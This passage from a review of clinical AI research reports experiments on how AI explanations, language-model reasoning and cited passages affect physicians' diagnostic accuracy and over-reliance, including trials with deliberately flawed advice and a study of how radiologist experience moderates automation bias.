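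Experiments that included such a comparison have had mixed results. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, radiologists looking for lung lesions reached an average balanced accuracy of 83.8% with explanations and 79.1% without. Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to patients with and without the disease. Both groups detected 90.4% of lesion cases, so the gain seems to have come from fewer false alarms. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons in which the AI's prediction raised accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding a map of the areas that influenced the prediction raised accuracy to 88.5%, but this further gain was not significant.

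### Written advice from language models

Doctors must interpret the coloured areas of a heatmap themselves, whereas a language model can supply a full medical argument. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment by Umerenkov and colleagues in which language model explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, although many of the explanations contained errors.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do and how to evaluate their output critically. Between June and August 2025, each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as ordinary medical references. Half the physicians got the model's recommendations unchanged, while the other half got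 a version in which the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

Three doctors graded each physician's diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps, without knowing which group the physician was in. Physicians given error-free AI recommendations scored 84.9%, and those given flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. The first-choice diagnosis was right 90.5% of the time in the error-free group and 76.1% in the flawed group.

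The effect of an individual error was probably larger. If the errors lowered scores only on the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so some physicians assigned flawed advice never read it.

The trial had no group without ChatGPT, so the 14-point difference between good and partly bad advice combines the harm of the errors with the loss of whatever help the correct advice would have given. It also had no untrained group, so it shows that training didn't make physicians immune to bad advice, but not whether training helped. The flawed recommendations reached different conclusions from the sound ones, and the trial didn't compare the same wrong diagnosis with and without reasons. It therefore tested the effect of wrong advice and provides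 little evidence about the effect of explanations.

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) varied the AI's explanation. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 published cases, each with a short description and a scan. A control group worked without AI, and the others saw one of three kinds of output from GPT-4: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of the five most likely diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

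The researchers left GPT-4's mistakes in, and these happened to produce nearly all of the four combinations of a right or wrong diagnosis with a right or wrong explanation. The table shows how often radiologists gave the model's diagnosis as their own. For the lists, the model's diagnosis means the first one listed.

| | Diagnosis only | List of five | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's accuracy | 75% | 65% | 80% |
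| Followed: diagnosis right, explanation right | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Followed: diagnosis right, explanation wrong | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Followed: diagnosis wrong, explanation right | 25.0% | 63.3% | – |
| Followed: diagnosis wrong, explanation wrong | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than the control group and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only a diagnosis. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the model's errors.

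The table supports that conclusion only when step-by-step reasoning is compared with the lists. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with almost no explanation. Like the exam-problem traces that Palod and colleagues tested, the reasoning didn't protect readers from wrong answers or visibly hurt their judgment. Mistakes in the reasoning also didn't put radiologists off correct diagnoses, which they followed 94.0% of the time.

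Part of the 7.2-point advantage came from the model itself, which was right on one more case in 20 when it wrote out its reasoning. The advantage remained after statistical adjustment for the model's errors. But on cases where the model's diagnosis and explanation were equally right or wrong in all three formats, accuracy was 94.0% with reasoning and 89.6% with the diagnosis only, and the reasoning had no significant effect. The researchers point out that this comparison leaves out the cases where the model's help made the most difference.

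Radiologists did worst with the lists. This is surprising because doctors learn to consider several diagnoses to avoid settling on the first. In three of the seven cases where the model's first choice was wrong, the list included the right diagnosis further down. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues suggest that five named options look complete, so radiologists stop thinking of others. The lists also gave a reason for each diagnosis but no reason against the first, so they weren't two-sided explanations. But the model made different mistakes in each format, and its seven wrong first choices may have been easier to believe than the four or five wrong diagnoses in the other groups.

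### Citations that seemed to support a wrong answer

A doctor who doubts a model's argument can look at its sources. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, using CORA, a system that answers questions about skin disease. CORA gave only its chosen answer and passages from guidelines and a textbook, with no argument of its own.

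The 46 physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions twice, first alone and then after seeing CORA's answer. Between the two attempts, they had to say whether each passage contained enough information to support CORA's answer. Kim and colleagues found that most people who see links under a chatbot's answer never open them, but these physicians had to assess every passage.

Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. Based on the published counts, CORA itself was right about 87.5% of the time, so the physicians would have done better by always copying it. When CORA was right and the physicians had been wrong, they switched to its answer in 64% of cases. When it was wrong and they had been right, they gave up their answer in 35% of cases. They showed some discernment, but the results depended heavily on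 how they had judged the passages.

| | At least one passage seemed to support CORA | No passage seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right: physician corrected a wrong answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| CORA wrong: physician kept a right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Chanda and colleagues see a safety risk in the lower left-hand figure. A passage about the right disease or drug can look like proof of a wrong answer, even though no passage could have supported one. Physicians who took such a passage for proof mostly abandoned a correct answer.

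The researchers acknowledge that the experiment doesn't show the passages caused this, because supportive and unsupportive passages weren't assigned at random. Physicians who were already starting to accept CORA's answer may have read the passages more generously, so their ratings could be a result of changing their minds rather than the reason they did. The alarming figure also comes from only 23 decisions.

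In the cases in the table, physicians found support for 71% of CORA's right answers and 48% of its wrong ones. Reading the passages gave them some information about whether CORA was right, but they trusted it too much. Since everyone saw the passages, the experiment can't show whether physicians would have resisted wrong answers better without them. Chanda and colleagues propose an experiment that would test this by pairing right and wrong answers with passages that support them, contradict them or merely share their topic, and with no passages.

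### How much experience helps

Wrong advice misled many of these participants, though all were professionals. The most experienced might still resist it better. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes the clearest test of this, by Dratsch and colleagues. 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms on a standard scale while a supposed AI suggested a grade for each. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build confidence in the system, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

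| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the AI's suggestions were right, but when the suggestions were wrong, the most experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the least experienced. Even the most experienced got more than half of those mammograms wrong. The AI made 12 errors in 40 cases, more than a hospital would tolerate, and radiologists who expected a reliable product had little reason to look for so many.

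In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, 86 intensive-care doctors chose doses of two drugs for patients described on a screen. An AI's suggestions strongly influenced them, regardless of their clinical experience. Experience may matter less here than in radiology because a range of doses can be reasonable, whereas a radiologist can sometimes see that a grade is wrong.

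Knowledge seems to help most when people who know the subject can see a mistake in the explanation itself, as the bird experts could with the mismatched photographs. The evidence for a benefit is weaker among laypeople who only felt they knew a news topic or an exam problem.

In Prinster and colleagues' study, radiologists rated the AI's correct advice as much more useful than its wrong advice, while other doctors' ratings differed less. But a radiologist who finds advice less useful may still follow it, and doctors aren't always good judges of what has influenced them. For some patients, the intensive-care doctors also saw which facts had contributed most to the suggested dose. Adding this explanation didn't make the suggestion influence their prescriptions more, and doctors' ratings of the explanation's usefulness were unrelated to whether it had changed the dose.
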